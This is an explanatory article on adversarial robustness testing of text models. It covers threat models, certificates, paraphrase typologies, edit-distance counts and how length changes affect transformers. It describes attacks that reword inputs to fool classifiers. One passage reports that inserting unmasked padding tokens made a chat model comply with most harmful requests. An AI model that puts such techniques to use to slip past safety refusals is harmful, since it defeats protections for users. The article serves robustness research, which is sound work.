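# Paraphrase beyond word substitution in adversarial robustness testing of language models

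## What a robustness test of a text model is, and what counts as a paraphrase

A robustness test of a text model checks whether the model still gives the right answer after someone rewords its input. The models range from small classifiers, which sort film reviews into positive and negative or emails into spam and not spam, to large language models that write free text. These tests matter partly for security, because spammers reword their messages to get past filters. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report for the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace research on such attacks back to 2004. The tests also matter for judging competence, because if a model classifies one wording correctly and an equivalent wording wrongly, its ordinary test score probably overstates what it has learned.

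Much of this research studies only one kind of rewording, replacing a word with a similar one. People also paraphrase by adding, dropping, merging and reordering words, and results for word replacement may not hold for these other changes.

### From words to a label

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a sentence gives cost as the reason for a rejection. For the sentence "The committee rejected the proposal because it cost too much," the right answer is "yes".

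Before the classifier processes the sentence, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. The sentence has ten words, or eleven units with the full stop. Large language models generally count the full stop separately, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Developers commonly build the list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, by byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts from single characters (in practice, bytes), finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds the merged pair to the list, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The resulting vocabularies hold 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most English words are one token each, and rarer words are split into pieces.

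The number of words in a text can differ from the number of tokens. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o treats "anyhow" as one token in the middle of a sentence, but "Anyhow" at the start as two. Moving a word to the front of a sentence, or replacing a common word with a rare synonym, can therefore change the number of tokens without changing the number of words. Any count of changes therefore needs to state its unit. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) counts whatever stands between two spaces as one token, and keeps that count separate from the model's own tokeniser.

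Next the model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of d numbers that represents it. For a text of L tokens x₁, …, x_L, the embeddings φ(x₁), …, φ(x_L) form an array of L rows and d columns, which is the input to the rest of the model. Models differ in how they process this array. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) tested several designs on film reviews. Their simplest one averages the word embeddings and passes the average through a small neural network to get a single number, whose sign decides between "positive" and "negative". An average ignores order, so this model cannot distinguish a sentence from the same words shuffled. Their other designs take word position into account by processing neighbouring words together, or the text in sequence, before averaging.

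### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model errs although the correct answer has not changed. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a conventionally trained classifier correctly rated a review as negative when it contained the words "I've finally found a movie worse than", but rated it as positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

The condition about the correct answer is easy to meet with images, because an attacker can change pixels by amounts too small for anyone to see. Words can't be changed by such small amounts. Vassilev and colleagues name this as one of the two main difficulties with text. The other is that the altered text has to preserve the meaning of the original.

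A threat model states which changes an attacker may make and how many. (It usually also states what the attacker knows: everything about the model in a "white-box" attack, little beyond its answers in a "black-box" one.) Jia and colleagues write theirs as a list of permitted words for each position. If S(x, i) is the set of words that may stand at position i, including the original word, then the attacker may choose any text in

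B(x) = { x̃ : x̃ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) for every i }.

If "committee" may become "panel" or "board", and "rejected" may become "refused" or "declined", the example sentence has 3 × 3 = 9 versions, all ten words long. For the film reviews in their experiments, the median number of versions was 10³¹ and the largest was 10²⁷¹, so nobody can try them all.

Huang and colleagues instead set a budget. They define an edit as the deletion, insertion or substitution of one token, and allow every text within r edits of the original:

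B_r(x) = { x̃ : dist(x̃, x) ≤ r },

where dist is the smallest number of edits that turns one text into the other. This set contains texts of different lengths. It also contains a great deal of nonsense, because nothing in the definition refers to meaning. The word lists of Jia and colleagues have at least a rough check built in: they take the candidates for each word from its eight nearest neighbours in a collection of embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to keep antonyms far apart.

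For large language models, even defining the set is difficult. *Position* (2025), an essay on adversarial research since the arrival of these models, points out that threat models now often have no bounds, so the attacker may prompt the model in any way or even retrain it. It concludes that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Most of the precise definitions come from work on classifiers with a fixed list of labels, which are much cleaner test cases.

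### What a test can show

An attack on an input is a search through the permitted altered texts for one that the model gets wrong. If the search finds one, the model fails the robustness test for that input. Anyone can confirm this by running the model on the altered text and checking that the correct answer is still the same.

A search that finds no failure shows much less than one that does, because the attack tried only some of the permitted texts and a better attack might find a failure among the rest. This happens regularly. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones; in one case, one group of researchers circumvented 13 published defences. Trying rewordings at random is an even weaker test. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) looked at the space of permitted word replacements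 around each text and found that in 90.66% of these spaces, the model withstood a random replacement with a probability above 0.9. Yet almost all of the spaces contained adversarial examples. These made up a very small proportion of the permitted texts, but an attacker who searches for them can still find them.

To establish that no failure exists, one needs a certificate: a guarantee that no change in a stated set alters the model's answer. For a model f and a budget of r edits, it has the form

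f(x̃) = f(x) for every x̃ in B_r(x).

A certificate guarantees that a model's answer stays the same for every allowed variant of a text. It comes from a mathematical argument about the model, so it does not depend on how hard anyone searched for a variant that changes the answer. Some certificates hold with certainty, others with a stated probability. Failing to produce a certificate does not show that the answer can be changed, since the method of proof may be too coarse for the model. A certified answer can also be wrong, in which case the certificate guarantees the same wrong answer for every variant. Researchers who report accuracy therefore count only inputs where the answer is both certified and correct.

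Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a given attack. The figure should be reported with the name of the attack, because a stronger attack can only lower it. Jia and colleagues define the term more strictly, as the share of inputs for which the model classifies every permitted version of the text correctly. They cannot compute this share directly, so they use accuracy under an attack as an upper bound and the share of certified inputs as a lower bound. The gap between the bounds varies greatly between models. On 1,000 film reviews, a model they trained specifically for certification had an upper bound of 75.0% and a lower bound of 74.2%. For a model of the same design, trained on extra copies of the reviews with randomly replaced words, the bounds were 35.2% and 0.3%. On 349 of the 1,000 reviews, the attack found no failure of this second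 model, but certification could not rule one out.

### Sameness of meaning

A paraphrase is a text that says approximately the same thing as another in different words or structure. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) follow linguists in requiring only approximate equivalence, whereas logicians would prefer exact equivalence. They accept "their buses seat 40 students each" and "their buses cram in 40 students each" as paraphrases, although the second implies a complaint. They even accept "might accommodate" in place of "seat".

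Paraphrase has a one-way relative, textual entailment. One text entails another if a person who reads and trusts the first would infer that the second is most likely true. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, use the example of "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa", which entails "Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci". The reverse does not follow, since people also speak of the work of a composer. In their logical notation, where φ₁ and φ₂ stand for the meanings of two texts and B for the knowledge that all speakers share, the texts are paraphrases if

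(φ₁ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₂ and (φ₂ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₁,

that is, if each follows from the other together with B. Entailment needs only one of the two halves.

The difference between entailment and paraphrase usually matters when a text is shortened. "Yahoo's buyout of Overture was finalized" entails "Yahoo bought Overture", but Madnani and Dorr, in *Generating Phrasal and Sentential Paraphrases*, do not count these as strict paraphrases because the second omits some of the content. Likewise, "The committee rejected the proposal" follows from the example sentence but omits the reason. A classifier that checks whether cost was the reason should change its answer to "no", so a tester would be wrong to record that change as a failure.

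People who label paraphrases can be looser than the logical definition. One change that Bhagat and Hovy tested replaces an action with its possible later effect, as when "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" becomes "Google bought YouTube". They made ten sentence pairs of this kind, and their two annotators accepted 70% of them as paraphrases on average. Such a label doesn't establish whether either text entails the other, and Kovatchev (2022), in *Paraphrasing, Textual Entailment, and Semantic Similarity Above Word Level*, presents a corpus with independent annotations for paraphrase and entailment. Texts that people accept as paraphrases therefore may not have the same correct answer, depending on the task. Whether buses "seat" students or "cram in" students should not affect the output of a classifier that sorts news by topic, but it probably should affect the output of one that detects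 criticism.

A series of replacements that each roughly preserve meaning can also end in a word with a very different meaning. Jia and colleagues considered making a model robust by giving the same embedding to all words connected through a series of permitted replacements. This would have put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

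### One sentence and its rewrites

The table applies several changes to the example sentence. The word counts ignore punctuation.

| Change | Result | Words | Cost still the reason? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | The committee rejected the proposal because it cost too much. | 10 | Yes |
| Synonym | The panel rejected the proposal because it cost too much. | 10 | Yes |
| Inserted word | So the committee rejected the proposal because it cost too much. | 11 | Yes |
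| Deleted word | Committee rejected the proposal because it cost too much. | 9 | Yes |
| Passive voice | The proposal was rejected by the committee because it cost too much. | 12 | Yes |
| Clause moved to the front | Because it cost too much, the committee rejected the proposal. | 10 | Yes |
| Inserted "not" | The committee rejected the proposal not because it cost too much. | 11 | No |

Leaving "not" aside for now, these are all reasonable paraphrases. The deletion reads like a headline, and "So" suggests an earlier sentence, but neither changes the reason for the rejection. Bhagat and Hovy single out switching between active and passive as a change that often preserves meaning most strictly.

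A test or guarantee limited to one-for-one word replacement covers only the sentence with "panel". The insertion, the deletion and the passive all change the number of words, so they are outside the permitted set no matter how many synonyms the lists contain. Moving the clause keeps the same ten words, but producing the result by replacement would mean replacing "committee" with "it" and "rejected" with "cost", which no list of similar words would allow.

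The abstract of the paper by Jia and colleagues gives paraphrasing as its example of a seemingly harmless change that can fool a model. The method covers word replacement only, as the abstract also makes clear, and the authors name insertions and deletions as something they would like to handle next. Huang and colleagues put the limitation bluntly: inserting a single word would void any certificate based on substitution. (The model may well still get the longer sentence right. There is just no longer a guarantee that it will.)

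Allowing insertions as well creates another problem, because one added word can change the correct answer. With "not" added, the committee still rejected the proposal, but for some other reason, so the correct answer flips. Counted in edits, this sentence is as close to the original as the one with "So", and closer than the passive, which means the same as the original. If a threat model permits any one inserted word, a certificate for the example sentence guarantees that the classifier answers "yes" to both sentences with an added word, and for the one with "not" that is a guaranteed mistake. Huang and colleagues suspect that something similar explains one of their results. Their certified classifier lost more accuracy on film reviews than on any of their other datasets, scoring 88.26% compared with 93.47% for the ordinary model, and they suggest that the verdict of a review is more likely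 to depend on a single word such as "not".

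## The kinds of change that paraphrases make

Knowing which changes people make when they paraphrase helps testers decide which ones to include in a robustness test. Linguists and computer scientists have classified these changes in several typologies, mostly for tasks such as shortening texts or detecting plagiarism. The typologies sort paraphrases by different criteria. They also describe changes to language, so testers need to work out separately how each type changes a sequence of tokens.

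### What the typologies sort by

In *Tree Adjoining Grammar and the Reluctant Paraphrasing of Text*, Dras (1999) aims to make a finished text meet an outside limit, such as a conference's page limit, while changing it as little as possible. Dras collects mainly syntactic paraphrases from style guides, grammars and studies of editing, and sorts them by their effect on the text into change of perspective, change of emphasis, change of relation, deletion, and clause movement. A change of perspective turns "Steven made an attempt to stop playing Hearts" into "Steven attempted to stop playing Hearts". "Made" has almost no content, so it disappears once "attempt" becomes a verb. Other changes in this class join two sentences into one.

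Bhagat and Hovy sort paraphrases by the change in vocabulary. Their 25 operations include replacing a word with a synonym, a word with a negated antonym, and an actor with an action ("rash drivers" becomes "rash driving"). They treat any other change to the sentence as a side effect. In 20 of the 25 definitions, they note that the operation may also add or delete function words, the short grammatical words such as "of" and "was".

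*Paraphrase Scope and Typology* (Vila Rigat, 2013) classifies paraphrases by linguistic level. The typology in this thesis also appeared the following year in an article with Martí and Rodríguez. Each type is named after the change that triggers the others. If a verb becomes an adjective, for instance, the words around it usually have to move or change too, but all these changes together count as one "derivational change". The 24 types fall into five classes: changes to words, changes to structure, changes in how the meaning is spread over the words, miscellaneous changes such as reordering and addition or deletion, and limiting cases such as identical text. The thesis also surveys earlier typologies and counts 54 types in the one by Dras.

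*ETPC* (Kovatchev, Martí and Salamó, 2018) extended this scheme to 27 types. It divided word substitution by whether the two words have similar meanings in general, have similar meanings only in context, or name related things. It also marked which types can change the meaning of the text. Eleven of the 27, including substitution, can either preserve the meaning or change it. For example, "beat" and "battled" are similar words with the same grammatical role, but a man who battled cancer did not necessarily beat it. *Paraphrase Types for Generation and Detection* (Wahle, Gipp and Ruas, 2023) used 26 of these types to train and test language models.

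Different typologies can classify the same change differently. Bhagat and Hovy class the change between "fog" and "a wall of fog" as a metaphor substitution. Vila Rigat classes it as a "synthetic/analytic substitution", a switch between compact and spelt-out wording, along with the change between "Tina's birthday" and "the birthday of Tina". Comparing frequencies across typologies is therefore risky, even when the types have similar names.

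### From types to operations

Six mechanical operations can describe most of these changes. Three are the edit operations of substituting, inserting and deleting a token. The others are reordering, merging (several words or sentences become one) and splitting (one becomes several), each of which can require more than one edit. According to Vila Rigat, an earlier thesis by Bhagat linked lexical changes to substitution, addition or deletion, and permutation. The table similarly links a wider range of types to operations, using examples from the typologies, some shortened. Length is measured in words.

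| Type | Example | Operations | Length changes? | Order changes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synonym | Google bought YouTube → Google acquired YouTube | Substitute | No | No |
| Inflection | lost in the street → lost in the streets | Substitute | No | No |
| Looser substitution | a teaspoonful of vanilla → very little vanilla | Substitute, delete | Yes | No |
| Format | 1.5% → 1.5 percent | Split | Yes | No |
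| Contraction | does not fit → doesn't fit | Merge | Yes | No |
| Punctuation | in full, with interest → in full with interest | Delete | Only in tokens | No |
| Change of word class | Pat boasted about his work → Pat spoke boastfully about his work | Substitute, insert | Yes | No |
| Compact to spelt-out wording | wildlife television documentaries → television documentaries about wildlife | Insert, reorder | Yes | Yes |
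| Negated opposite | Pat ate → Pat did not starve | Substitute, insert | Yes | No |
| Converse | Google bought YouTube → YouTube was sold to Google | Substitute, insert, reorder | Yes | Yes |
| Passive | Pat loves Chris → Chris is loved by Pat | Substitute, insert, reorder | Yes | Yes |
| Ellipsis | Chris can run fast, too → Chris can, too | Delete | Yes | No |
| Subordination | the examiner who was kind → the kind examiner | Delete, reorder | Yes | Yes |
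| Joined sentences | He is willing to leave. This made Gillian upset. → His willingness to leave made Gillian upset. | Merge, substitute, delete | Yes | No |
| Reported speech | "She is mine," said the Great Spirit → The Great Spirit said that she is hers | Substitute, insert, reorder | Yes | Yes |
| Change of order | First we came to the palm trees → We came to the palm trees first | Reorder | No | Yes |
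| Addition or deletion | a gloomy little dungeon → a little dungeon | Delete | Yes | No |
| Meaning spread differently | The scenery was altogether more tropical → which added to the tropical appearance | No word-for-word match | Can change | Can change |

Most of these changes can also be reversed, so that insertions become deletions and merges become splits. Only substituting a synonym or changing an inflection keeps the number and order of tokens the same, and only if each word is one token.

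The passive is a single linguistic type that combines several operations. Changing "Pat loves Chris" to "Chris is loved by Pat" requires swapping the two names, inserting "is" and "by", and replacing "loves" with "loved". Swapping the names alone gives "Chris loves Pat", which reverses who loves whom, and inserting "is" alone gives "Pat is loves Chris", which is ungrammatical. An attack that makes one edit at a time and keeps only fluent sentences with the original meaning is therefore unlikely to arrive at the passive.

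Real paraphrases also combine types of change. In one pair from the corpus of Kovatchev and colleagues, the first sentence is "A federal magistrate in Fort Lauderdale ordered him held without bail." The second begins "Zuccarini was ordered held without bail Wednesday by a federal judge" and then names the city and the state. The writer switched to the passive, replaced "magistrate" with "judge", used the man's name instead of "him", and added the day and the state. Together, these changes lengthened the sentence from 11 words to 15.

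### How often each kind occurs

The best counts come from this corpus, the Extended Typology Paraphrase Corpus (ETPC). Kovatchev and colleagues built it from a collection of 5,801 sentence pairs from news stories. Earlier annotators had labelled 3,900 of the pairs as paraphrases and 1,901 as non-paraphrases. Linguists then marked the changes in each pair, noting the type of change and the words involved. The percentages below come from Kovatchev and colleagues and are shares of everything marked in the paraphrase pairs. The counts below come from Wahle and colleagues and cover the whole corpus.

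| Type | Share in paraphrase pairs | Count in whole corpus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition or deletion | 25.9% | 4,733 |
| Word or phrase substitution (three types) | 25.4% | 5,502 |
| Identical stretches of text | 17.5% | 1,782 |
| Change of order | 3.9% | 857 |
| Compact or spelt-out wording | 3.8% | 888 |
| Punctuation | 3.8% | 293 |
| Spelling | 2.9% | 628 |
| Inflection | 2.8% | 606 |
| Subordination and nesting | 2.1% | 468 |
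| Meaning spread differently | 1.5% | 152 |
| Passive and similar alternations | 0.7% | 161 |

In the paraphrase pairs, writers added or dropped material about as often as they substituted it. Each type accounts for about a third of the changes, excluding identical stretches and the other limiting cases. Some substitutions are not one-for-one, since the type includes phrases of different lengths, such as "whom" and "to him". A test that only replaces single words therefore omits at least two-thirds of the changes in these paraphrases.

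The number of pairs that contain a change other than replacement would be even more useful, because one inserted word is enough to put a sentence outside a replacement-only threat model. The published tables are not enough to calculate this number, because they count changes, and one pair can contain several. Additions and deletions average about 0.8 per pair, but some pairs may have three and others none. The corpus is public and records every change, so anyone could compute the number from it.

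News stories may not be typical. Bhagat and Hovy labelled the changes in 30 pairs from the same news collection and 30 from a collection of alternative translations, and the mix differed a lot. Synonyms made up 19% of the changes in the news pairs and 37% in the translations. These percentages exclude plain additions and deletions, because Bhagat and Hovy discarded every phrase without a counterpart in the other sentence before counting. Vila Rigat's work on plagiarism is better evidence that the pattern extends beyond news, because the changes plagiarists used most were word substitutions and additions or deletions.

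### Where the typologies disagree

Deletion is the most common change, and researchers disagree most about whether it counts as paraphrase, because the shorter text often contains less information. Dras, who needs to save space, includes a class for deletion and requires only that the two texts be interchangeable for the purpose at hand. Bhagat and Hovy have operations for ellipsis and for function words, but none for dropping content. Madnani and Dorr would not count a sentence that omits some of the content as a strict paraphrase.

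Vila Rigat treats the loss of content in paraphrases as a matter of degree. Shortening "John began reading a book" to "John began a book" loses little, because readers can infer what people usually do with books. Shortening "I went to my favourite beach" to "I went to the beach" loses more, because readers can't infer that the beach is a favourite. Vila Rigat includes both in the typology and lets researchers decide how much loss to accept for their task.

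Kovatchev and colleagues' annotations suggest that it is hard to tell from the type of change alone whether it preserves meaning. Additions and deletions were the most common change in the paraphrases, and also the most common reason why other pairs failed to be paraphrases. They made up 52% of the meaning-changing differences and occurred in 65.5% of the non-paraphrase pairs. A tester who generates deletions therefore can't assume that the correct answer stays the same.

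Researchers also disagree about whether paraphrases can rely on knowledge that is not in the text. Bhagat and Hovy accept "The government declared victory in Iraq" and "Bush declared victory in Iraq" as paraphrases, and changes of this kind made up 32% of their news sample. Vila Rigat excludes paraphrases that depend on facts about the world or the situation. Kovatchev and colleagues take a position in between, including types for words that match only in context, such as "cargo" and "explosives" in a story about a ship. Bhagat and Hovy also differ from Vila Rigat on tense. They list "Pat loved Chris" and "Pat loves Chris" as paraphrases, though they warn that such changes may be less accurate, while Vila Rigat rejects "She lives in Barcelona" and "She had lived in Barcelona".

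Some definitions are looser than any of these typologies. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) lists one that counts sentences as paraphrases if they appear in similar contexts, and another that includes simplifying difficult sentences. The computational linguist Hirst allows paraphrases to be true under different conditions, provided the conditions are compatible. His definition is too weak for a robustness test, because two compatible statements can still require different answers, though it may suit studies of how people restate ideas.

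### Which types language models can recognise and produce

Wahle and colleagues tested whether models can tell these types apart. They trained several models on part of ETPC, then measured how often each model correctly judged whether two sentences were paraphrases and how often it named the right type for a changed stretch of text. The models found the first task easier. DeBERTa, the best of four smaller models, scored 83.0% on the first task and 65.0% on the second. GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, scored 90.4% and 76.8%.

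They also asked models to produce paraphrases of given types, and scored the results by how many words and phrases they shared with a human-written version. On one such measure, BLEU, GPT-3.5 scored 27.1 with a few examples in the prompt and 55.9 after training on ETPC. These scores are weak evidence that the model made the requested change, because a sentence can share most of its words with the human version and still lack that change.

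For that reason, the human judgements that Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) collected in *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models* are more informative. They chose ten of the most frequent types and ten sentences for each, and had GPT-3.5 apply the type to each sentence in five ways: with only a definition in the prompt, with one example, with five examples, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with a version of the model trained on ETPC. Fifteen annotators then judged whether each of the 500 results kept the meaning and contained the requested change.

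The success rate was 82% for both changes of order and spreading the meaning differently, 78% for word substitution, and 72% for addition or deletion. It was 64% for punctuation, 60% for spelling, 46% for changes of word class, 40% for inflection, 38% for subordination, and 34% for switches between compact and spelt-out wording. The definition of spreading the meaning differently is loose enough that many free rewordings would satisfy it, which may explain its high score even though it sounds like the hardest change. The model did worse when a change in one part of the sentence forced grammatical changes elsewhere.

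Of the five techniques, step-by-step reasoning most often produced the right type of paraphrase, with a success rate of 69%. The version trained on ETPC did worst, at 50%, possibly because the pairs in that corpus usually mix several changes, so a model trained on them does not learn to make one at a time. Annotators who ranked the successful paraphrases liked those from the five-example prompts best, so step-by-step reasoning did not produce the most natural sentences.

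These figures are rough because each combination of type and technique was tested on only ten sentences, and only one person judged each result. On a few control examples that everyone judged, annotators agreed well about meaning (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and less well about whether the type was right (0.68). The dataset, APTY, contains these 500 judgements and 300 more on versions of Llama 7B, a much smaller model. Llama made the requested change in 14% of cases without extra training and in 34% after training on the annotators' rankings. Both models are old, and current ones probably do much better.

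The errors are still a useful warning for anyone who uses a language model to write test cases. In 60% of its failures, GPT-3.5 made a different type of change from the one requested, and in 21% it returned the sentence unaltered. Only 17% of the failures changed the meaning, so a check on meaning alone would have passed most of them. The unrequested changes were most often to single words, so a test set labelled "subordination" could consist largely of word replacements. GPT-3.5 could not be relied on to catch this itself, because it agreed with the annotators on whether the type was right in only 43% of cases when Meier and colleagues gave it the same instructions.

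## How insertion, deletion and reordering change length and position

A tester who allows added, dropped and moved words needs to measure how much a text has changed. Hamming distance and edit distance both count a replaced word as one change, but they can give very different results for an inserted word. The comparisons below count whole words and ignore capitals and punctuation.

### Measuring the distance between two texts

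Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Replacing "committee" with "panel" in "The committee rejected the proposal because it cost too much" changes one position, so the distance is 1. For texts of different lengths the measure is undefined, and the usual way round this is padding, which means adding filler tokens to the shorter text. With "So" in front, the sentence has eleven words, so the original needs one filler token:

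| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | the | committee | rejected | the | proposal | because | it | cost | too | much | (filler) |
| With "So" | so | the | committee | rejected | the | proposal | because | it | cost | too | much |

All eleven positions differ. Putting the filler at the front of the original would reduce the distance to 1, but a word added at the end would then change every position.

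Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, define it by a recursion that works through both texts from the front. Write |x| for the length of x, and x′ for x without its first token. Then

- d(x, y) = |x| if y is empty, and |y| if x is empty;
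- d(x, y) = d(x′, y′) if x and y start with the same token;
- d(x, y) = 1 + min{ d(x′, y), d(x, y′), d(x′, y′) } otherwise.

The three options in the last line are deleting the first token of x, inserting the first token of y, and substituting one for the other. In the version with "not" before "because", the first five words match and add nothing to the distance, leaving "because it cost too much" and "not because it cost too much". Inserting "not" adds 1 to the distance, and the remaining words are identical, so the total is 1. For texts of 10 and 11 words, a program can store the result for every pair of remaining endings in a table of only 11 × 12 = 132 entries.

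A related measure is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Bar-Lev, Etzion and Yaakobi (2022), in *On the Size of Balls and Anticodes of Small Diameter*, give a recursion for its length L, this time working from the end. If the last tokens match, L is one more than for the texts without them. If they differ, L is the larger of the two values obtained by removing the last token from one text or the other. If only insertions and deletions count as edits, the distance between texts of n and m tokens is n + m − 2L. (Bar-Lev and colleagues reserve the name "Levenshtein distance" for this version, while most papers on robustness also allow substitutions.)

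The table compares the original sentence with several others. The last row is an unrelated sentence, "My sister sells fresh bread near our old railway station."

| Compared with the original | Positions that differ, with filler at the end | Edit distance | Longest common subsequence | Cost still the reason? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Panel" for "committee" | 1 of 10 | 1 | 9 | Yes |
| "So" added in front | 11 of 11 | 1 | 10 | Yes |
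| First "the" dropped | 10 of 10 | 1 | 9 | Yes |
| Passive | 11 of 12 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| Because-clause moved to the front | 10 of 10 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| "Not" added before "because" | 6 of 11 | 1 | 10 | No |
| Unrelated sentence | 10 of 10 | 10 | 0 | No |

Edit distance works well for insertions and deletions but badly for long moves. Moving the because-clause to the front takes ten edits, because its five words must be deleted and inserted again. Replacing all ten words also takes ten edits, so the paraphrase is as far from the original as the sentence about bread. The longest common subsequence distinguishes the two, because the move leaves each clause intact. If edit distance allows only insertions and deletions, the paraphrase is at distance 10 and the unrelated sentence at 20.

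Reordering takes few edits when the moved text is short. Changing "First we came to the palm trees" to "We came to the palm trees first" alters all seven positions but takes only two edits, one deletion and one insertion. Exchanging two neighbouring stretches of text takes at most twice as many edits as there are words in the shorter one. Swapping two neighbouring words therefore takes two edits, although a variant called Damerau–Levenshtein distance counts this swap as one.

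### How many texts are one edit away

Suppose a text has n tokens and an attacker can choose from a vocabulary of V tokens. Each token has V − 1 possible replacements, so n(V − 1) texts are one substitution away.

For insertions, there are n + 1 gaps and V tokens to put in them, which gives (n + 1)V combinations. But some produce the same text: adding a second "cost" before the existing "cost" has the same result as adding it after. Each of the n tokens causes one such duplicate, so the number of different texts is

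(n + 1)V − n = (n + 1)(V − 1) + 1.

Deletion gives at most n texts, and fewer if a token occurs twice in a row, since deleting either copy has the same result.

In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues assume a vocabulary of 50,265, the size used by RoBERTa, the language model they tested. A ten-word sentence then has 502,640 possible substitutions, 552,905 insertions and 10 deletions. A test that allows only substitutions therefore covers at most 47.6% of the texts one edit away.

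The share falls when the attacker can make two edits. Pi and Zhang (2025), in *Minimum size of insertion/deletion/substitution balls*, give general formulas for the number of texts that an attacker can reach with up to p substitutions, or with exactly t insertions:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵖ C(n, i)(V − 1)ⁱ and Σᵢ₌₀ᵗ C(n + t, i)(V − 1)ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of n. With a large vocabulary, almost all texts two edits away contain two new words. In a ten-word sentence, there are 45 ways to choose two words to replace, and 66 ways to place two inserted words among the resulting twelve. Combining one insertion with one replacement gives another 100 patterns. Replacements alone therefore make up 45 of 211 patterns, or about 21%.

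Two guarantees with the same radius can therefore cover different numbers of texts. On short news items, Huang and colleagues' edit-distance guarantee and an earlier one for replacements both had a median radius of two words, but the median number of texts covered was at least 2.5 times as large for edit distance. These counts measure the size of a threat model, but they are a poor guide to how many paraphrases are covered, because nearly all the texts are nonsense such as "The committee rejected the proposal because banana cost too much."

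### How models handle a change of length

The simplest classifier that Jia and colleagues tested, which averages the word embeddings, accepts texts of any length. If m is the average for the original ten words and e is the embedding of "so", the new average is

(10m + e)/11 = m + (e − m)/11.

Inserting "so" changes the average by one-eleventh of the difference between "so" and the average word, even though every position in the padded text differs. Moving the because-clause leaves the average unchanged. A large Hamming distance therefore doesn't imply a large change in what the model computes.

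Most current language models are transformers, in which each token draws information from other tokens through a step called attention. They accept texts of different lengths, but several parts of the process affect what happens when the length changes.

Programs usually batch texts into an array whose rows have equal length, so they add filler, called padding, to the shorter texts. A mask makes the model ignore the padding. If a programmer forgets the mask, the model treats the padding as part of the text. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) simulated this mistake by putting up to 128 unmasked padding tokens in front of prompts to ten chat models. Answer quality fell sharply with four or more padding tokens in both Llama 2 models and in Qwen 1.8B. When asked "Are you a human?", the smaller Llama 2 model answered sensibly with four padding tokens, gave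 an empty answer with eight, and wrote gibberish with sixteen. Llama 3.1 8B mostly refused harmful requests with fewer than 32 padding tokens, but complied with 77.5% of them at 128. The padding hardly affected the Gemma models.

Correct masking should prevent these effects. They matter for robustness tests because a longer paraphrase can change the amount of padding in its own row or in the rest of the batch. A faulty program could then make a model look sensitive to paraphrase when it is actually affected by padding. Running some of the texts one at a time, without padding, would help to catch this. Another solution is to remove the padding. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) describes ModernBERT, a model for classification and search that joins the texts of a batch into one long sequence and keeps attention within each text.

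**Truncation.** Programs often cut off any text that exceeds a model's maximum length. According to Warner and colleagues, many systems still use older models with a limit of 512 tokens, compared with 8,192 for ModernBERT. If a film review fills all 512 places, adding one token at the front pushes out the last one, so the insertion also causes a deletion. A longer insertion could push out a closing sentence that contains the verdict. Deleting words can bring in text that was previously cut off.

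**Position encoding.** Attention by itself takes no account of word order, so most transformers add information about position. In older designs, the model learns a separate embedding for each position and adds it to the embedding of the token there. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, write the result for token wᵢ at position i as

xᵢ = θ_W[wᵢ] + θ_P[i],

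where θ_W holds the token embeddings and θ_P the position embeddings. Putting "So" in front changes the second term for all ten original words.

Sinha and colleagues isolated this effect by renumbering the positions of words without changing the words themselves, so that a sentence might start at position 101. They then tested whether models still preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Performance dropped a lot for GPT-2, OPT and BART, but not for RoBERTa. GPT-2 assigned more than 70% of sentences their highest probability when they started at the normal position. Accuracy also fell when the researchers trained models on a task with one starting position and tested them with another. These last tests used shifts of 100 to 300 positions, far more than a typical paraphrase causes, so they are weak evidence about the effect of adding one word.

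*SHAPE* (2021) tested something closer to paraphrase by moving actual text. The researchers gave translation models ten sentences at a time and moved the first sentence to the end. The quality of that sentence's translation fell much less for a model trained with shifted positions than for one trained with ordinary absolute positions. Some sensitivity to reordering can therefore come from how a model learned positions, and training can reduce it.

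ModernBERT and many large language models instead use rotary position embeddings, which *Beyond Sequence Order* (2026) explains. Attention compares two vectors, a query and a key, to determine how strongly one token draws on another. The model splits each vector into pairs of numbers and rotates pair t by the angle pω_t, where p is the token's position and ω_t is a fixed frequency. When the model compares tokens at positions p and p′, position affects the result only through the difference, (p − p′)ω_t.

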